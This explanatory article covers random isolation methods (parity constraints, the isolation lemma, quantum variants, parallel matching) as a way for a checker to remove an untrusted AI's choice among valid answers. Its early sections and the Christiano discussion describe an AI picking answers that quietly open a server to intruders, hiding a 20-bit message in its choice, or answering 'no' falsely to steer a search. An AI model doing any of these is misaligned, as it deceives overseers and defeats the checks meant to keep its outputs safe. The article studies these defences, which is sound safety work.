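# Isolating one valid answer: the Valiant–Vazirani reduction, the isolation lemma and random constraints set by a checker

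## Why would a checker want only one valid answer to remain?

Isolation, in theoretical computer science, is the use of random choices to reduce a question's many correct answers to exactly one. Valiant and Vazirani (1986) introduced the technique in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* to settle a point about why some computational problems are hard. Their method adds random conditions to a question so that, with some probability, only one answer meets them all. Another method, from 1987, assigns random weights to the parts of an answer and selects the answer with the lowest total weight. Both became standard tools of complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. In a 2010 proposal for AI safety, someone who can check answers but cannot find them might use isolation to stop the supplier from choosing among the correct ones.

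Suppose a bank runs a server with 100 on/off settings, and its engineers keep a list of rules that the settings must obey. For example, if remote login is on, logging must be on, and at least one of three backup services must run. A program can quickly test any proposed configuration against the whole list. Nobody at the bank can find a configuration that passes, so the engineers ask an AI system for one. There are 1,048,576 configurations that pass, and the system can find all of them, but it sends back only one.

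Even if the test accepts every configuration that obeys the rules and rejects all others, the AI system still chooses which of about a million valid configurations the bank will run. If 1,024 of them also open the server to intruders in a way no rule covers, a uniformly random choice would pick one of these about once in a thousand times. A system that favours them can pick one every time and still pass the test. The system can also use its choice to send a message. With 2^20 = 1,048,576 valid configurations, it can match a different one to each string of 20 bits, which is enough to spell any four-letter word to a reader who knows the code.

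The engineers should write better rules, which will deal with the flaws they can describe. But the AI system can still choose among the configurations that pass, and the engineers would have to know nearly everything about the answer beforehand to write rules that allow only one. Isolation reduces the options using conditions unrelated to what the answer is good for, in the hope that the configuration is then determined by chance rather than by the AI system.

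Proof checks in mathematics commonly accept many different proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the AI model Claude. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, the release was about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, with no version for human readers. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proves the hypothesis. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later said he had aimed for length and that most of the material was probably unnecessary. If so, a much shorter proof would have received the same certification. Neither account suggests that anyone misused this freedom. But a proof with twenty places where either of two steps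 would work has 2^20 valid versions, and 17 million lines could contain far more than twenty such places.

### Checkable questions

A question is checkable when an efficient test exists for proposed answers. Write x for the question, w for a proposed answer in the form of a string of n bits, and R(x, w) for the test, which outputs 1 if w passes and 0 if it fails. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. A string that passes is a valid answer, or witness, and N is the number of them:

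N = |{ w ∈ {0,1}^n : R(x, w) = 1 }|

The checker sets the question and runs the test. The answerer, possibly an AI system, searches for a valid answer and submits it. The answerer's favoured set is the set of valid answers it would like released.

For the bank, x is the list of rules, n = 100 and N = 2^20. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, roughly 1.3 × 10^30, so one string in 2^80 is valid. A checker who guessed at random, a trillion times a second, would wait about 38,000 years on average for a hit. (Clever search does far better than guessing, and existing software solves many questions of this size outright. A hundred bits keeps the arithmetic readable; the cases that matter are those where the checker's own search fails.)

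The standard checkable question is satisfiability, or SAT. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes its best-known form, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of three variables or their negations, and the question is whether some setting of the variables to true or false makes the formula true. The single clause (x1 OR x2 OR NOT x3) fails for only one of its eight possible settings, the one with x1 and x2 false and x3 true, so N = 7. In a formula with more clauses, N may be 0 or very large. Testing a given setting takes one pass through the formula.

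Other checkable questions can be translated into this form using Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. For a fixed x, a circuit can carry out the test R by taking the n bits of w as input and outputting 1 or 0. To turn the circuit into a formula, one adds a variable for each gate's output and clauses that force each gate to behave correctly. The input determines the value of every gate, so the formula has exactly as many satisfying settings as the circuit has valid inputs. Results about SAT therefore apply to these other questions too. A checker can also add a new condition to any checkable question by adding gates to its circuit.

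NP is the class of yes/no problems of the form "does x have a valid answer?". SAT is NP-complete, which means an efficient method for SAT would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe no efficient method for SAT exists.

In practice, a checker still needs an answerer, even though OpenAI published an algorithm in October 2026 that refutes the exponential time hypothesis. This is the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. The algorithm also counts the satisfying settings, so it seems that a checker could use it to find N and the answers alone. But Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and so on every input that fits in any computer's memory. The theoretical gain also doesn't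 extend to all of NP because, as Computational Complexity explains, translating a problem such as Traveling Salesman into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears.

### Deciding that an answer exists, and obtaining one

Deciding whether x has a valid answer yields only one bit, but a checker can obtain a full n-bit answer by asking n more yes-or-no questions. In the standard method, once the checker knows that a valid answer exists, it asks whether any valid answer begins with 0. If so, it keeps the 0; if not, the first bit must be 1. It fixes each remaining bit in the same way. If the valid answers are 011, 101 and 110, the checker learns that one begins with 0, that none begins with 00, and that 010 is not valid, which leaves 011. For the bank's question, the whole procedure takes 101 replies.

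The trick always ends at the valid answer that comes first in dictionary order. So even without randomness, a party whose replies are all true can't influence which answer comes out, however many are valid.

The problem is the condition. The checker can require a valid string with every "yes" and have a sealed program inspect the string and report only whether it is valid, but it has no comparable way to check a "no". An answerer that has a valid string beginning with 0 can hide it by answering "no", which sends the search to strings beginning with 1. The procedure is also slow because it takes one question per bit, so an answer a trillion bits long would take a trillion questions.

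### Where the question about AI comes from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the matter in two posts on the web forum LessWrong. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) describes a way to run an untrusted AI under encryption, so that nothing it computes can affect the outside world except through a filter. If a problem has a single correct answer that a program can verify, the filter can release the output once it passes that check. If there are several solutions, Christiano noted, "we allow the AI to influence us by choosing which solution to provide".

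The follow-up, Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), gave examples of that influence. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be valid and still contain an encoded threat that tricks its readers into giving the AI more power. A program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. In the comments, a reader, jimrandomh, made the general point that a proof checker screens out incorrect information, but the AI can still turn every degree of freedom other than correctness against the reader. An AI asked directly for an answer would pick one that is, in jimrandomh's words, "correct, honest, and maximally poisonous to you".

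The remedy in Christiano's post starts with yes/no questions like those above and tries to reduce their number. Christiano suggests adding enough random constraints to leave exactly one solution, and only then letting a full message through the filter. In a comment, he sketched the arithmetic and credited the idea, from memory, to "probably Vazirani". If half of all possible proofs satisfy each constraint, then k constraints should leave about N/2^k of the N solutions. For the bank's million configurations, twenty constraints should leave about one.

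Christiano soon received objections about how the AI would behave under the proposed incentives and added a note that the scheme built around this suggestion does not work. He also concedes in the post that a solution nobody chose is only as safe as the typical solution. If almost all cancer cures also wiped out humanity, random constraints would not help. Neither point refutes the more limited idea that random constraints could prevent the AI from choosing which solution to give, so that idea is worth examining separately.

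### One technique, three aims

The random conditions are usually parity constraints. The checker picks a random subset of the answer's positions, say 3, 17, 42 and 88, and requires the bits there to contain an even number of ones, or an odd number, as decided by a coin toss. Each constraint removes about half of the valid answers, regardless of their merits, and only those that satisfy every constraint survive. In the method with weights, the checker instead gives each of the 100 positions a random whole number, adds up the numbers at the positions where an answer has a one, and asks for the valid answer with the smallest total. Isolation means that exactly one valid answer survives the constraints or, in the method with weights, that exactly one has the smallest total.

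People have wanted exactly one valid answer to remain for different reasons. Valiant and Vazirani wanted to compare the difficulty of problems. They observed that the number of solutions to every known NP-complete problem ranges from zero to exponentially many, and asked whether this variation is what makes the problems hard. They showed that it is not, because telling formulas with no solution from formulas with exactly one is as hard as SAT under randomized reductions (translations from one problem to another that use random choices and may fail with some probability). *The Pursuit of Uniqueness* (2022), which carries the result over to quantum computing, describes the ability to solve NP problems that have at most one witness as powerful enough to solve all of NP. One corollary is that a device that reported only whether a formula has an even or an odd number of solutions would, combined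 with isolation, be enough to solve SAT, since zero is even and one is odd.

The weights served to make a search land on one target. Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, sit in a ring and must pair up with their neighbours. They can pair as AB and CD, or as BC and DA. Four processors run at once, each deciding whether one particular pair belongs to the solution. The processor for AB may answer yes based on the first pairing while the processor for BC answers yes based on the second, which gives B two partners. No processor was set to favour either pairing, so the difficulty was a lack of coordination. Random weights, when they succeed, make one pairing the lightest, so every processor can decide whether its pair belongs to that same pairing.

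The theorems were not designed to take away an adversary's choice. Their guarantee covers a single random draw by the checker against a fixed set of valid answers. In the uses just described, a failed draw only wastes some computing time, because the algorithm tests each string it obtains against the original question and draws again if the string fails. Even a small probability of isolation is therefore enough. But an answerer that favours certain answers can exploit this process. If two answers survive, it can submit the one it prefers, and the checker, who sees one valid string, may not know there was another. If it dislikes the only survivor, it can claim to have found nothing and wait for a new draw. Even without such tactics, an average of N/2^k survivors doesn't guarantee that exactly one answer remains when that average is one. Twenty constraints leave one of the bank's million configurations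 on average, but one draw could leave none and the next could leave three.

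## How do random parity constraints leave a single answer?

If the bank uses twenty-one parity constraints instead of twenty, at least a quarter of all draws are guaranteed to isolate a configuration, whichever 2^20 configurations are valid. The proof is short and relies only on the fact that any two different answers pass or fail the constraints as if by separate coin tosses.

### Drawing the constraints

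For each constraint, the checker tosses one coin per position to choose the subset and one more to choose between odd and even, for a total of n + 1 tosses. For the bank, n = 100, so twenty-one constraints take 2,121 tosses.

Mathematicians write this as a set of linear equations over the two-element field, which is arithmetic on the numbers 0 and 1 with the rule 1 + 1 = 0. A sum of bits is then 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. The k chosen subsets form a matrix A with k rows and n columns, the k last coins form a vector b, and the survivors are the valid answers w with

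Aw = b

Suppose the valid answers are the four-bit strings 0011, 0101, 1001 and 1110, and write x1 to x4 for the bits. The checker first draws positions 1 and 2 and requires x1 + x2 to be odd. This removes 0011, where both bits are 0, and 1110, where both are 1. The checker then draws positions 1 and 4 and requires x1 + x4 to be odd. These bits are 0 and 1 in 0101, which passes, and 1 and 1 in 1001, which fails, so only 0101 is left. A different second draw might not have isolated an answer. Both remaining answers ended in 1, so a constraint on position 4 alone would have kept both or neither.

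### Pairwise independence

Let h(w) = Aw + b. In this arithmetic adding and subtracting are the same, so the survivors are the valid answers with h(w) = 0. A random function h from n-bit strings to k-bit strings is pairwise independent if, for any two different strings w and w′ and any two targets y and y′,

P(h(w) = y and h(w′) = y′) = 2^(−k) × 2^(−k)

A completely random function would have this property too, but it would be too large to write down. Bun (2023) points out in *Proof of Valiant-Vazirani, Counting* that its table takes k × 2^n bits. For the bank, that is 21 × 2^100 bits, whereas the parity constraints need only 2,121 coin tosses.

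Bun leaves the proof that Aw + b is pairwise independent as an exercise. For one constraint, take two different strings and a position j where they differ. The strings have the same parity on the chosen subset if it contains an even number of the positions where they differ, and opposite parities otherwise. The coin that decides whether j is in the subset switches between these two cases, so each has probability 1/2 however the other coins fall. The last coin decides which parity passes. If the strings have the same parity, both pass or both fail, with equal probability. If their parities differ, exactly one passes, and it is equally likely to be either. Each of the four outcomes therefore has probability 1/4. The k constraints use separate coins, so both strings pass all of them with probability 4^(−k), and the same argument covers any other pair of targets.

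The last coin also matters for the string of all zeros, which has an even number of ones in every subset and would survive every draw if the constraints always required an even count. Posov's *Valiant-Vazirani Theorem* (2006) gives a proof with constraints of that kind and has to treat the all-zero string separately. An answerer that favoured this string would benefit from even-only constraints.

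Any two answers survive independently of each other, but this independence can fail for larger groups. If the last of the four small answers were 1111 instead of 1110, it would equal the bit-by-bit sum, modulo 2, of 0011, 0101 and 1001, so it would survive whenever those three did. With two random constraints, the chance of isolation is 27/64 for the original four answers and 24/64 for the altered ones. The proof must cover every set of valid answers, including sets like the altered one, so it relies only on independence between pairs.

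Other families of constraints also work. *Probabilistic reductions* (2022), a set of lecture notes, also treats strings as elements of a number system with 2^n members and maps w to aw + c for random a and c. This takes only 2n coin flips, or 200 for the bank, and the checker can keep the first k bits of the result. Posov's second proof doesn't use pairwise independence. It requires w, read as a whole number, to leave a random remainder when divided by a random number. Its guarantee is much weaker, at 1/(32n^4 + 32n^3).

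### The chance that one answer survives alone

Let p = 2^(−k) be the chance that a given valid answer survives, so that the expected number of survivors is μ = Np. Take one valid answer w. It survives with probability p, and it survives together with any particular rival with probability p². There are N − 1 rivals. Subtracting p² for each of them leaves a chance of at least p − (N − 1)p² that w survives alone. (Draws in which several rivals survive get subtracted more than once, so the true chance can be higher. This is the first step of the counting method known as inclusion and exclusion.) Two answers cannot both be the only survivor, so the chances for all N answers add up:

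P(exactly one survives) ≥ N(p − (N − 1)p²) ≥ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

The right-hand side is largest at μ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. It is zero at μ = 1, so the checker should add one more constraint than the number that leaves one answer on average. Information about pairs alone cannot give a better bound. At μ = 1, that information is consistent with a process that leaves no answers about half the time, two answers about half the time, and almost never exactly one.

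For the bank, k = 21 gives an average of μ = 1/2 survivors, so at least half of all draws leave nothing. The average number of surviving pairs is just under 1/8, so at most one draw in eight leaves two or more configurations. At least a quarter of draws leave exactly one. Therefore, among draws that leave any configuration, at least two-thirds leave exactly one.

The calculation also shows that each configuration is the only survivor with a probability between 2^(−22) and 2^(−21), so none is more than twice as likely as another. One of the 1,024 configurations that open the server to intruders is the only survivor in at most one draw in 2,048, or at most one in 512 of the draws that leave a single survivor.

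Textbooks often give 1/8 where this calculation gives 1/4. Trevisan (2010), in *CS254*, considers a checker who knows N only to within a factor of two, 2^j ≤ N < 2^(j+1), and imposes j + 2 constraints, so μ lies between 1/4 and 1/2. The proof gets 1/8 because it uses the smallest possible N when it adds up the answers' chances of surviving and the largest possible N when it estimates the chance that a surviving answer is not alone. No N can be both, and *Probabilistic reductions* gets 3/16 over the same range by bounding μ(1 − μ) as a whole.

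Full independence is a benchmark for how much is lost by using only pairwise independence. If each of the N answers survived with probability p, independently of all the others, the chance of isolation would be Np(1 − p)^(N−1). For large N, this is close to μe^(−μ), where μ = Np, and it peaks at 1/e, or about 37 percent, when μ = 1. Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues (2008), in *The Pursuit For Uniqueness*, an early version of *The Pursuit of Uniqueness*, begin their account of the proof with such an ideal filter and then replace it with a pairwise independent one.

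The actual chance that parity constraints leave exactly one answer depends on the set of valid answers. Suppose the bank's rules fix 80 settings and leave the other 20 free. The constraints then become k equations in 20 unknown bits. With fewer than 20 equations, there are either no solutions or several. With 20 equations, there is exactly one solution if the matrix of coefficients is invertible. *Constant-Probability Witness Isolation Implies NP ⊆ P/poly* (Ben Daniel, 2026) gives the chance that the matrix is invertible as the product (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, which is about 29 percent for 20 factors. The table compares this case with the bound and with full independence, for N = 2^20.

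| Constraints k | Expected survivors μ | Guaranteed for any valid set, μ(1 − μ) | Fully independent survival | 80 settings fixed, 20 free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2 | none | 27.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 1 | almost none | 36.8% | 28.9% |
| 21 | 1/2 | 25.0% | 30.3% | 28.9% |
| 22 | 1/4 | 18.8% | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| 23 | 1/8 | 10.9% | 11.0% | 11.0% |

From 21 constraints on, the three columns are close together, so the checker loses little by relying on the pairwise bound, provided it uses too many constraints rather than too few.

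### When the number of valid answers is unknown

To choose k, the checker has to know roughly how large N is, and usually it does not. Counting the valid answers is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, and an untrusted answerer might lie about the count, so the standard reduction guesses k.

The checker needs only a rough guess of N because, as Aharonov and colleagues note, misjudging N by a constant factor changes the chance of isolation by only a constant factor. It can therefore choose among about n values of k instead of 2^n values of N. In Bun's version, the checker draws k uniformly from the n integers from 2 to n + 1. For every N from 1 to 2^n, at least one of these values puts μ between 1/4 and 1/2. The checker picks that k with probability 1/n and then isolates an answer with probability at least 1/8, so the overall chance is at least 1/(8n). With the sharper bound, *Probabilistic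 reductions* obtains 3/(16n), while Chang and Rohatgi, in *On Unique Satisfiability and Randomized Reductions*, quote 1/(4n) for the 1986 result. These bounds are usually written as Ω(1/n), meaning at least some constant divided by n.

For the bank, 3/(16n) is about one in 533. The true chance is higher because neighbouring values of k sometimes work too. The bounds for k = 21, 22, 23 and so on add up to about 2/3, so a random k isolates a configuration in at least one draw in 150. A checker who knew N would succeed in one draw in four. This gap widens as answers get longer. For an answer of a million bits, the same sum guarantees success in only one draw in 1.5 million. Ben Daniel reports that 1/n is still the best order of success achieved in general.

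### What the theorem proves

The Valiant–Vazirani theorem, as Trevisan states it, is that NP = RP if a polynomial-time algorithm can find the satisfying setting of every formula that has exactly one. The algorithm may do anything on formulas with several satisfying settings or none. RP is the class of yes/no problems for which an efficient randomized algorithm never answers "yes" wrongly and answers "yes" at least half the time when that is correct. NP = RP would give SAT and every other problem in NP an efficient randomized algorithm. The theorem also holds if the algorithm that finds the single satisfying setting is randomized and has a fixed chance of success.

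To prove this, Trevisan takes a formula with n variables and makes n + 1 copies, one for each j from 0 to n, adding j + 2 random constraints to copy j. The special algorithm runs on every copy, and the procedure accepts if any string it returns satisfies the original formula. If the original is satisfiable, then 2^j ≤ N < 2^(j+1) for some j, and that copy has exactly one satisfying setting with probability at least 1/8. Six rounds with fresh constraints raise the chance of success to at least 1 − (7/8)^6, about 55 percent. If the original is unsatisfiable, so is every copy, because constraints can only remove answers, and the procedure never accepts.

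Posov describes a version in which the special algorithm replies only "yes" or "no", and its reply is unreliable when a formula has two or more satisfying settings. The unreliable replies do no harm. If a copy has two or more satisfying settings, the original formula is satisfiable, so a "yes" is correct, and a "no" does not matter as long as some other copy has exactly one satisfying setting. If the original is unsatisfiable, every copy has zero satisfying settings, and the algorithm is reliable on all of them.

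To decide whether an answer exists, the checker can try every k without learning which copy had only one answer. But a checker who wants to take away the answerer's choice needs to know which copy that was. Suppose the bank submits all 101 copies and gets back a valid string for each of the first twenty. The copy with two constraints has about 262,000 valid strings, and the answerer could have returned any of them. A later copy may have had only one, but the returned strings don't show which copy that was.

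Dell, Kabanets and colleagues (2011), in *Is Valiant–Vazirani’s Isolation Probability Improvable?*, observe that the only known general way to get from such a list to a single formula is to pick one at random, which brings back the factor of n. One might hope to merge the list into one formula that has exactly one satisfying setting whenever some member of the list does. Chang and Rohatgi report that no efficient merging rule of this kind exists unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. (The hierarchy is a tower of problem classes built on top of NP, and most experts believe that its levels are all different.)

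Several formulas can be merged into one if the merged formula needs only an odd number of satisfying settings, rather than exactly one. Dell and colleagues describe adding one satisfying setting to each formula, combining the formulas so that their counts multiply, and adding one more setting at the end. If the counts are 0, 2, 1 and 4, the merged formula has 1 × 3 × 2 × 5 + 1 = 31 satisfying settings. The final count is odd exactly when at least one original count is odd. *Probabilistic reductions* uses 8mn independent trials in this way to reduce the chance of missing a satisfiable formula to 2^(−m). But an answerer asked for a satisfying setting of the merged formula in the example could choose any of the 31, so the answer is no longer unique.

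### Writing a parity constraint into a formula

These arguments require each constraint to be part of a formula made of short clauses. Translating a constraint directly into clauses makes the formula far too long. A random subset of the bank's 100 positions contains about 50, and half of the 2^50 ways to set those bits have the wrong parity. A clause on all 50 bits rules out only one setting, so a constraint on 50 bits would need 2^49 clauses, about 560 trillion.

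Oliveira (2022), in *Counting I Promise Problems, Unique-SAT*, gives the standard remedy of adding helper variables that keep a running total. The first helper holds the sum of the first two chosen bits, each later helper adds the next bit, and a final clause requires the last helper to have the right parity. Each step takes four clauses of three variables, so a constraint on 50 positions needs 49 helpers and 197 clauses. All twenty-one constraints together add roughly 1,000 helpers and 4,100 clauses to the bank's formula, though a formula of modest size can still be slow to solve.

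Like the gate variables of a translated circuit, the helpers create no extra satisfying settings, because the bits of the answer determine them all. Posov works through a chain for the constraint that x1, x2 and x4 contain an even number of ones. The chain starts with a helper fixed at 1, flips the value at each chosen bit that is 1, and must end at 1. For the answer 0101, the only helper values that satisfy the clauses are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. For 0011, the value flips only at x4, so the chain ends at 0 and no helper values satisfy the clauses.

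### Tests that are randomized or quantum

The tests so far either accept or reject each string, but a test can also make random choices and accept a string with some probability. In the class MA, the randomized counterpart of NP, the test accepts some string with probability at least 2/3 if the answer is "yes", and accepts each string with probability at most 1/3 if the answer is "no". Isolation then means that the test accepts one string with probability at least 2/3 and each of the others with probability at most 1/3.

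Random parity constraints may fail to isolate a good string when a "yes" question also has borderline strings, which the test accepts with probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Aharonov and colleagues give an example with two good strings in which all the remaining 2^n − 2 strings are borderline. Constraints strong enough to remove the borderline strings almost certainly remove both good ones too, while any weak enough to leave a good string also leave an enormous number of borderline ones.

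The solution is to move the threshold. The checker repeats the test to widen the borderline range, so that it runs from 1/n to 1 − 1/n, then cuts that range into n − 2 bands of width 1/n. At least one string lies above all the bands, so if every band held at least three times as many strings as the one above it, the lowest would hold at least 3^(n−2) strings. For n of 6 or more, that exceeds the 2^n strings that exist, so some band must hold fewer than three times as many strings as the one above it. If the checker treats that band as the borderline range, at least a quarter of the strings in or above the band lie above it, and random constraints leave exactly one string, from above the band, with constant probability. The checker does not know which band to use, so it tries them all, just as it tries every k. The same proof works for QCMA, where the checker has a quantum computer but the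 answer is an ordinary bit string.

The method fails when the answer is a quantum state. If two states are valid, so are all their combinations (superpositions), so even the smallest case has infinitely many valid answers. The natural substitute for a parity constraint is a random projection, a measurement that accepts about half of the space of states. Aharonov and colleagues prove that it accepts all the valid states with almost the same probability, and that the differences shrink exponentially as the number of quantum bits grows. A checker cannot detect such small differences, so the projection does not isolate one state.

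*On the power of a unique quantum witness* (Jain, Kerenidis and colleagues, 2009) gives a different method for when the valid states span only a few dimensions. It resembles a trick for ordinary strings described in *The Pursuit of Uniqueness*. If exactly two strings are valid, the checker can require both in dictionary order, which leaves only one valid pair without using randomness. When the valid quantum states span d dimensions, the checker requires a joint state of d registers that changes sign whenever two registers are swapped. Exactly one such state has all its parts valid. Since d is unknown, the checker tries every value up to a limit, which is practical only if the limit is small.

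For larger spaces of valid states, there is strong evidence against any general method. The parity construction adds conditions to the answer without using any details of the checker's test, so it would work the same way for any test. *On the complexity of unique quantum witnesses and quantum approximate counting* (Anshu, Haferkamp and colleagues, 2024) proves that no quantum procedure that treats the test as a black box in this way can isolate quantum answers in general. A successful method would have to use the structure of the particular problem. The paper gives one for certain physical systems in which a small local disturbance turns one low-energy state into a mixture of many others. For these systems, the checker can single out one joint state of two copies of the system.

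## How do random weights single out one answer?

If the bank gives each of its 100 settings a random weight from 1 to 10,000, then in at least 99 percent of draws exactly one valid configuration has the lowest total. The engineers don't need to know how many configurations are valid, whereas parity constraints required a rough count. The 99 percent bound follows from the isolation lemma, which Mulmuley, Vazirani and Vazirani proved in *Matching is as easy as matrix inversion* (1987) as a step towards a parallel algorithm.

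The lemma is about sets. An answer of n bits corresponds to the set of positions where it has a one, so 0101 is the set {2, 4}, and it weighs as much as positions 2 and 4 together. Take n elements and any family of sets of these elements, as long as the family has at least one member. If each element independently gets a random whole number from 1 to d, then

P(exactly one set in the family is lightest) ≥ 1 − n/d

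With n = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, the lightest set is unique with probability at least 99.9 percent, whether the family has two members or 10^299. For example, there are about 2.7 × 10^299 ways to choose 500 elements out of 1,000. The lightest of these sets consists of the 500 elements with the smallest weights, and it is unique unless the 500th and 501st smallest weights are equal. The sets' totals all lie between 500 and 500 million, so on average more than 10^290 sets share each possible total, but ties among heavier sets do not affect whether the lightest is unique.

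### The threshold of a single element

The four people in the ring can pair up as AB and CD or as BC and DA. Suppose CD weighs 4, BC weighs 3 and DA weighs 6, and the checker has not yet drawn a weight for AB. The pairing of BC and DA weighs 9, and the pairing of AB and CD weighs 4 plus the weight of AB. They tie only if AB weighs 5.

Once the weights of all the other elements are fixed, an element x has at most one threshold, a weight at which one lightest set can contain x while another doesn't. Let a be the smallest total among the sets without x, and b the smallest total among the sets with x, not counting the weight of x. If x weighs less than a − b, every lightest set contains x, and if it weighs more, none does, so the only possible threshold is a − b. The other weights determine a − b, and the checker draws the weight of x independently of them, so the weight of x equals a − b with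 probability at most 1/d.

If two sets tie for lightest, some element belongs to one of them and not to the other, and that element must have hit its threshold. There are n elements, so the chance that any of them does so is at most n/d. The proof adds up n small risks, one per element, and the number of sets never enters. (The argument still works if every set starts with a fixed extra amount. The bank could therefore rank its configurations by running cost and use random weights only to break ties.)

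When a draw fails to isolate one answer, at least one of its weights can be calculated from the others. Agarwala, Alekseev and Vinciguerra (2025), in *Linear Matroid Intersection is in Catalytic Logspace*, use this to solve a generalisation of the matching problem with borrowed memory, which already holds other data that must be intact at the end. Their algorithm reads its weights from that data. If the weights fail to isolate a solution, it erases a weight that can be calculated from the others, which frees a little space, and tries another in its place. After enough failures, it has room to run an ordinary algorithm, and it then recalculates the erased weights to restore the data.

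### Sharper bounds

The 1987 bound guarantees nothing when d is no larger than n. *A simple proof of the Isolation Lemma* (Ta-Shma, 2015) gives a shorter proof that also covers this case. Any set that contains another set of the family can be dropped, because it is always heavier than the set it contains. If all weights are at least 2, lowering the weight of each element of a lightest set S by 1 makes S the only lightest set. The total of S falls by the number of its elements, while the total of any other set falls by less because that set lacks some element of S.

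Two different starting weightings never lead to the same result, because anyone who sees the result can identify S as its only lightest set and add the units back. There are (d − 1)^n starting weightings, so at least that many of the d^n possible weightings isolate a set:

P(exactly one set is lightest) ≥ (1 − 1/d)^n

*New proof of the Isolation Lemma* (Jukna, 2015) notes that this is at least 1 − n/d, and that adding units instead of subtracting them proves the same bound for the heaviest set.

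In July 2026 the exact minimum followed. Faber and Harris (2026), in *The singleton hypergraph is extremal for the Isolation Lemma*, proved that if no set in the family contains another, the number of isolating weightings is at least

n × (0^(n−1) + 1^(n−1) + … + (d − 1)^(n−1))

They had conjectured this in *Tight bounds and conjectures for the isolation lemma* (2016). The bound cannot be improved, because the family of n one-element sets meets it exactly. In that family, a weighting isolates a set when exactly one element has the smallest weight. For n = 3 and d = 4, if the smallest weight is 1, there are three choices for the element that has it and 3 × 3 choices for the other two weights, giving 27 weightings. Smallest weights of 2 and 3 add 12 and 3, for a total of 42 out of 64. Ta-Shma's argument guarantees 27, and the 1987 bound guarantees 16.

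| Elements n | Largest weight d | 1 − n/d (1987) | (1 − 1/d)^n (2015) | Exact minimum (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 25% | 42% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | none | 36.8% | 58.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.90% | 99.90% | 99.95% |

For large weights, the new bound halves the guaranteed risk of a tie. It makes more difference when weights have to be small.

The proof compares an arbitrary family with the family of one-element sets, starting with weightings whose smallest weight is 1. For these weightings, the one-element sets have a unique lightest member exactly when a single element weighs 1. Faber and Harris link each such starting weighting to weightings that isolate a member of the other family. If some lightest set leaves out the element that weighs 1, they lower the weights in that set by one, as Ta-Shma does. If every lightest set contains it, that step would reduce a weight to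 0, so they lower only some of the set's other weights and divide a unit of credit among the ways to do this. The credit from each starting weighting totals at least one unit, and the credit to each isolating weighting totals at most one, so there are at least as many isolating weightings as starting ones. If the smallest weight is above 1, subtracting the same number from all weights reduces the problem to this case. Faber and Harris acknowledge ChatGPT's help in discovering the argument with divided credit.

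### Unequal chances

Ta-Shma can drop the sets that contain other sets because they are never the lightest. This matters to a checker who wants to pick an answer by chance, because some valid answers may have no chance of being picked. Among the valid answers 0011, 0101, 1001 and 1111, the last can never be lightest, since it has ones wherever 0011 does and two more. If 1110 replaces 1111, it is lightest only when position 4 weighs more than the two heaviest of the other three positions together. With a wide range of weights, this happens in about one draw in 16, while each of the other three answers is lightest in about five draws in 16. With two random parity constraints, these four answers are equally likely to be the only survivor.

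Answers with few ones are more likely to be singled out, which would benefit an answerer whose favoured set consists of such answers. The checker can remove this bias by tossing a coin for each position to decide whether its weight counts when the bit is one or when it is zero. The lemma still applies, because the coins only relabel the bits. But some valid answers can still be far more likely to be chosen than others. Suppose the valid answers are one string of 100 bits and the 100 strings that differ from it in a single bit. The first string is lightest only if changing any one of its bits would add weight, which has a probability of 1 in 2^100. An even choice among the 101 valid answers would pick it about once in a hundred draws.

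### A matching from one determinant

Mulmuley and colleagues devised the lemma for finding a perfect matching, and any perfect matching will do. A perfect matching between workers and jobs gives each worker one job and each job one worker. As Limaye and Husfeldt (2026) explain in *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC*, the standard algorithms enlarge a matching one pair at a time, and each step depends on the earlier ones. Extra processors therefore do little to speed up these algorithms, but many processors working together can compute determinants very quickly.

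The determinant of a square table of numbers is a sum with one term for each way to choose one entry from every row, with no two in the same column. Each term is the product of the chosen entries, with a plus or minus sign. If rows stand for workers, columns for jobs, and the table has a 1 for each allowed pair and a 0 for every other, then each perfect matching contributes +1 or −1, and these contributions can cancel. In the ring of four people, with A and C as rows and B and D as columns, all four pairs are allowed, so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, even though two perfect matchings exist.

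Replacing the ones with random numbers makes such cancellation unlikely. This gives a fast parallel test, due to Lovász in 1979, of whether any perfect matching exists, but the test does not construct one. In the ring, every pair belongs to some perfect matching, so all four processors would get a yes. Testing the pairs one at a time would resolve the conflict, but the processors would have to wait for each other. *Unambiguous Computation* (Vijaykumar, 2016) compares the problem to electing a leader among separate parties that can hardly communicate. If there is a unique lightest matching, all the processors can choose that one.

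Saberi sets out the algorithm in *Perfect Matching Testing via Matrix Determinant*. With m allowed pairs, it gives each pair a random weight from 1 to 2m, so the lightest matching is unique in at least half of all draws. It then replaces the 1 in the table for each pair with 2^w, where w is the pair's weight. A matching of total weight W therefore contributes 2^W or −2^W to the determinant.

Suppose there are three workers and three jobs, and these are the weights:

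| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Worker 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Worker 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The six possible matchings weigh 6, 14, 15, 15, 16 and 24, and the determinant is

2^6 − 2^14 + 2^15 − 2^15 − 2^16 + 2^24 = 16,695,360

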